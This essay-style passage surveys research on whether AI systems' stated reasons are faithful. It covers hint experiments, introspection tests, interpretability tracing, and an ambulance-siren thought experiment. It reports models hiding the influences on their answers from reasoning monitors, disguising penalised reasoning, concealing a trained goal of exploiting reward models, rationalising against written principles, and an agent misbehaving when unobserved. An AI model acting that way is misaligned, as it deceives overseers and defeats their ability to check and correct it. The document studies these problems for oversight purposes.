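Another test shows how this method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had originally intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More probably, the added sentence made the text's subject more prominent. It was meant to change only the user's knowledge, but it changed the request as well. An ambulance inspector could make the same mistake, because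 telling the system that a patient has already had treatment might also lower the priority of the call, and the system might turn off the siren for that reason.

Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, but only if the agent chooses the best available policy after every possible change to its environment and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one. These are strong assumptions, and real systems don't always meet them. If an ambulance leaves its siren on after its patient has recovered, it may never have been using the siren for the patient, or may just have failed to notice the recovery.

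The same approach has attracted interest in law, where intent can matter as much as what someone did. *Intents in Actions* (Halpern and Friedenberg, 2025), presented at a conference on artificial intelligence and law, addresses the subject.

### Why behaviour fits many goals

The ambulance that fails to notice a recovery illustrates a more general difficulty. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent's goal as a reward function R and its decision procedure as a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, the agent's way of behaving, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

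Many pairs produce exactly the same policy. For any agent at all, these three will do:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its goal is to do precisely what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option for its goal, and its goal is to avoid doing what it does.
- The agent has no goal, and its decision procedure produces this behaviour regardless.

These explanations are absurd for a person, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't exclude them by preferring simpler ones. Any full description of a goal and a planner also describes the policy, because we can run the planner on the goal, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs takes only a few more lines than the policy, so they are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The true explanation of a fallible agent may well be more complicated. To choose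 between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about how the agent's goals relate to its behaviour, and can't get them from the behaviour alone.

There can also be several plausible explanations. The ambulance that misuses its siren when nobody is watching might be competently pursuing the goal of saving time without getting caught. Or it might aim to help urgent patients but mistakenly treat every patient as urgent when the monitoring is off, perhaps because a software fault links the two signals. Both explanations predict all eight rows of the table, so more trips of the same eight kinds would not show which is correct. If the first is correct, the ambulance's plan in case 6 is to save time whenever nobody is watching, which fails the generalization test because the city would watch more closely if every ambulance did the same. If the second is correct, its plan is to help urgent patients,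 which passes the test, and it is wrong only about the facts.

Hooker and Kim define reasons as what the agent believes justifies an action, and on that definition the two explanations describe different plans. A regulator might still reasonably ignore the difference, because the ambulance needs fixing on either explanation. If the agent's reasons are just the conditions under which it acts, the table already lists them.

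Ward and colleagues reach a definite answer about intentions by assuming that the agent responds optimally to every change, which rules out the faulty ambulance in advance. The assumption may be reasonable for a well-tested system, but it needs support other than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

People face the same problem when they interpret each other, and they usually succeed because they can assume that others want roughly the same things and make roughly the same mistakes. Hooker's hope that we will learn to read the motives of machines depends on finding assumptions that work as well for them. It helps that engineers know what they rewarded during training, but an agent can learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it was rewarded for collecting coins and learned to run to the end of the level.

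### Extracting rules from a trained system

Kim and colleagues suggest how their scheme could cover trained systems. Engineers can derive rules that approximate a machine learning system's behaviour, and "perhaps subject them to ethical evaluation". The system would then have readable action plans.

The approximation can leave out the behaviour that matters. Suppose a network controls the siren on 100,000 trips and misuses it on 400 of them. An extraction program proposes a single rule: use the siren if a patient is in urgent need and the siren would save time. If the rule matches the network on every other trip, it is 99.6 per cent accurate. The rule also passes the generalization test. All the misuse falls within the remaining 0.4 per cent, which an engineer could easily dismiss as noise.

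Demanding greater accuracy might lead the program to add rules such as "use the siren on route 12 between 4 and 5 pm when the depot is short of vehicles" to capture the last 400 trips. Each new rule may cover so few trips that it passes the test by itself. The inspector would have to merge these rules into a more general plan, as with the 58,800 handwritten instructions. But the designer derived those instructions from one plan, whereas training may have produced the network's habits without one, so the inspector could be inventing a rationale by merging the rules.

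Even rules that match the network on every trip would describe only when the siren comes on. They would not distinguish an ambulance that is avoiding detection from one with a faulty sensor. They would also depend on the extraction program's vocabulary. If the program has data on districts but none on insurance, it will produce rules about districts.

Extracted rules would be more useful if engineers let them control the ambulance in place of the network. Inspectors could then check them as they check handwritten rules, because the rules would produce the behaviour, not just summarize it. This also fits Kim and colleagues' main proposal that the ethically relevant part of a system should consist of rules. The ambulance might lose some of the network's skill on unusual trips. But if engineers installed only the rule about urgent patients, the 400 misuses would stop, whatever had caused them.

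## Checking the reasons of language models

A language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, can write an account of what it does, unlike a network that only controls a siren. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide from a dispatcher's notes whether an ambulance should use its siren. The dispatcher writes that the patient has chest pain and private insurance that pays extra for a fast trip. The model turns the siren on and gives the chest pain as its reason. An inspector who doubts this can read the reasoning the model wrote before it decided, ask the model about the decision afterwards, or examine the computation inside it.

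### Written reasoning and the hint experiment

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like good evidence, because a reason stated before an act could at least have influenced the act. But the text may leave out something that had more influence. Researchers check for this by planting an influence of their own:

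1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

They usually report the share in step 4 as a faithfulness rate. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased models with suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct option. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the method to six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1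 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the models did not omit the hints to be brief.

Young ran the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, which may be all that a user reads.

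These rates are inexact, partly because they depend on how cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The choice of hint can matter even more. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Results on hints may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hint experiments but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Models can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument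 each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on this measure but were still not entirely faithful.

### Mentioning a factor and acting on it

The hospital's model could mention the patient's private insurance but justify the siren only by the chest pain. A hint experiment might count this as an acknowledgement, though nothing in the text indicates that the insurance affected the decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore count only chains of thought that record a decision to tailor the answer.

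They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of a person's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which models use to look things up. If F is the share of answers that follow the person's preference, and V is the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision to follow it, then F(1 − V) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording that decision. For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those record the decision, this share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

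For all 15 models, V was lower for raw material than for summaries, and lower for tool results than for users' messages. The silent share was between 0.03 and 0.21 higher for tool results than for users' messages, even though the evidence was worded identically. This is a problem for the hospital, because its model would probably learn about the insurance from a tool result, by looking up a patient record. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably remove the difference.

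Some of the silent answers may match a preference by coincidence, since each preference has only two sides. In those cases there is no decision to record. Coincidence could also explain part of the gap, because if a model uses tool results less, a larger share of its matching answers will be coincidences.

A chain of thought that omits a decision may still contain enough clues for a reader to infer it. Researchers call this property monitorability, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test for it:

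- **Intervention tests:** researchers change the input, confirm that the behaviour changes, and see whether a reader can detect the influence.
- **Process tests:** the model solves a problem that has a known set of solution paths, and the reader looks for the path it took.
- **Outcome-property tests:** the reader looks for signs of a known property of the answer.

Another model usually reads the chain of thought. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), for example, also gives that model the context of the task, but not the final answer.

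Gema and colleagues asked the model GPT-5.6-Luna to score how far each answer was tailored to a preference. An answer that followed a preference scored higher than one from the comparison group 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of this accuracy came from the answers themselves. Adding the chain of thought improved the result by only one or two points when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

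*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports internal evidence that models trained to follow instructions also often settle on an answer before they start to reason. When this happens, the reasoning cannot have produced the answer. It might still correctly describe what did, just as a driver who switches on the siren at once can truthfully explain why a minute later.

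### From one factor to the general reason

At best, the hint experiment shows that one factor changed the model's answer to one question. It deletes the professor's suggestion, but testing for maximality also requires replacing it. If the model would have followed a suggestion from anybody, then "a Stanford professor suggested B" states its reason too narrowly, although a hint experiment would score that explanation as faithful.

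Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, for example by replacing words, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code that generates random numbers and has two parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The error was therefore caused by names that suggest a range, not by the particular words "max" and "min".

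The question about day care works the same way for the ambulance driver. Each investigation costs only a dollar or two. The hospital could use the same method to find out whether its model responds specifically to private insurance or to any sign that a patient is rich. But the method finds only the generalizations that the investigating system tests. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important influences, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

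The method also finds causes, which may not be reasons in Hooker and Kim's sense. Nothing suggests that Gemma treated the parameter names as a justification for its answer. The hospital's model might likewise respond to insurance without treating it as a justification.

### Asking a model about itself

If the inspector asks the hospital's model whether the insurance mattered, the model may answer correctly without any access to its own workings. It can guess, as most people would, that sirens depend on medical need. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause the report.

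Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this causal link by altering the state. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters, subtracted its activations for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations in a separate conversation. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. With injections of suitable strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about zero and cites later work in which light training raised detection to up to 95.5 per cent.

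Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows a model monitoring its own states. They added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without changing its activations. Four models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

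Detecting a concept is far from knowing one's reasons, but another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing that. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and gave a reason for thinking of it. Its report of an intention depended on an earlier internal state, as a genuine report should. But it made up the reason, as people did when they explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

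### Reports of what guides a choice

The best evidence that models can report their reasons comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. Each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and chooses the option with the higher score:

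score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ measure the attributes and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they would weigh each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights that the models' own choices implied.

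| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, guessing | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between reported and actual weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring them shows that the reports account for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the weights before the extra training, and a little over half afterwards. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. The extra training also improved reports about preferences that the models already had. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, since training on the choices could have separately taught them to describe those choices.

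We learn more about an agent's reasons from a set of weights than from an acknowledged hint, because the weights cover every choice of the same type. But the experiment cannot test maximality. The researchers named the five attributes and drew the weights at random, so there was no broader reason behind the weights to discover. If Macbeth liked high ceilings and natural light because he wanted to feel less shut in, accurate weights for both would still leave out that reason.

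### Predicting what a model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by their usefulness. If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

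gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 per cent for the weakest model to about 36 per cent for the best. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

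One of these failures comes close to a test of maximality. GPT-5.2 had to decide what a vehicle should do if going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so its stated conditions were not sufficient for its choice. The men died both times, so its real plan may have been to spare women when the numbers are equal.

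This rationale is too broad because it leaves out a condition on which the choice seems to depend, whereas a padded rationale is too narrow. Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal might be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma. An inspector would have to vary the case further to find out whether the pedestrians' sex made the difference.

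Researchers disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that outsiders cannot learn. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two models on records of both models' behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both results could be right, because a model may know its own habits better than an outsider who has seen little of its behaviour, but an outsider with enough examples can learn them equally well.

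These habits can change with further training, and a model's descriptions of them might then go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to state whether removing a cue would change its answer. They based the target statements on the behaviour of an earlier version of the model and also trained the model to keep behaving like that version, but its behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour differed, its statements matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments of Reddit posts, and 63 per cent for refusals. In the hint task, changes to the model's activations that shifted its answers also tended to shift its statements about them, with a correlation of 0.89. The answers and the statements therefore seem to share some computation.

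Training a model to report its internal signals accurately doesn't guarantee that its reports depend on those signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to give accurate reports but failed tests in which researchers altered the signals. Including such alterations in the training improved the reports. A regulator who checks only whether a model's statements are accurate would not notice this problem until the model's behaviour changed.

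### Tracing and altering internal features

Researchers can also look for a reason inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a more readable "replacement model" that imitates it. The replacement model has 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers map which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Because the map describes only the replacement model, they check it by suppressing or injecting features in Claude itself.

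For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answers "Austin". The map shows that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step.

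Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applies the same method to written reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, as its chain of thought stated. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested result. A hint experiment could show that the hint changed the answer. Tracing also shows that Claude built the argument from the answer, although the text presents the answer as the argument's conclusion.

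A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the model has nothing to gain from the error. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it did this, it describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

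These methods explain only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose their published examples from these successes. In 2025, understanding the map for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and the hospital's model would process far longer records.

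Faster tools have not yet solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations and describe them in words or as lists of concepts. None of them helped another model predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. At the hospital, such a tool might report that the model was representing both insurance and urgency, which the inspector could have guessed from the patient's record.

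Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, so their result does not count against experiments like the one with Texas and California. Such experiments could in principle help establish maximality. An inspector could replace the model's representation of private insurance with one of celebrity or political influence and see whether the siren still comes on. If it does, the model is probably responding to something broader, such as importance. But a replacement on one prompt shows only what happens on that prompt, and researchers' labels for features are rough.

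Internal evidence has sometimes revealed a general goal. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the models that score its answers. It tended not to disclose this when asked, but its features revealed the goal. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such successes may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. A planted goal often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the insurance is listed in the patient's record.

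### Rewarding a model for acceptable reasons

Once inspectors can read a model's reasons, its developers may be tempted to reward it for good ones, but rewarding reasons that look acceptable can make the model's stated reasons less faithful. Suppose the hospital's model also earns reward for bringing in money, and the developers lower its score whenever its reasoning mentions insurance. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring insurance or by still using it without mentioning it. Training is likely to favour the second option, because the model then continues to earn the reward for bringing in money.

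*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) cites earlier work in which models penalized for the content of their reasoning learned to disguise it. Stated reasons can also diverge from behaviour without such a penalty. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used rewards that led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

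Some misleading reasons have causes other than this kind of pressure. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models hide their use of sensitive facts. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, whereas changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. A developer who punished every misleading explanation as a lie would therefore often be punishing models for describing their reasons poorly.

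### Models that reason from written principles

Howe and Carroll also studied what happens when a model's training conflicts with written principles. They rewarded copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, for different habits. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, while others learned to prefer safe or risky options, or immediate or later payoffs. They then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite behaviour.

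The more training the models had received, the less they followed the constitution and the more they twisted its principles to justify what they did. One argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because the anger it provoked would raise awareness and lead to change. The models' arguments followed their training rather than the principles. A copy trained to play safe found arguments for safety in a constitution that favoured risk, and a copy trained to take risks did the reverse.

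Howe and Carroll point out that such reasoning could still be faithful, in the sense that the text accurately records the model's steps. This is a problem for the generalization test because the essay argument might be the only rationale the model ever states. An inspector could test it carefully without learning that the model would have found another argument if this one had failed. The inspector would do better to block the argument, for example by stipulating that nobody will read the essay, and see whether the model still writes it.

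Howe and Carroll put their principles in the prompt, after training had formed the habit. Developers can instead train a model to reason from written principles from the start, so that its habits and principles agree. This should improve its conduct, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the principles produce that conduct. A model might turn on the siren because it applied a principle about urgent patients, or training might have taught it separately when to use the siren and which principle to cite.

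The hospital could try to separate these possibilities by changing the principle. Suppose its model has learned to use the siren only when delay could endanger the patient. The hospital amends the principle to include patients in severe pain, gives no examples, and presents a patient with a broken leg. If the model quotes the amendment but leaves the siren off, the principle affects only its words. If the model turns the siren on, the principle can guide its decisions, though this doesn't prove that it guided earlier trips. To test those, researchers could suppress the model's internal representation of the principle in recorded cases and see whether its decisions change.

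Written principles are usually broad, so a model that cites a principle is more likely to leave out a relevant condition than to add an irrelevant one. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures left out a condition. The hospital should also present pairs of patients who have the same symptoms but different insurance. If the siren comes on more often for the insured patients, the model's behaviour depends on a condition that the principle does not mention. Inspectors should then run the generalization test on a plan that includes that condition.
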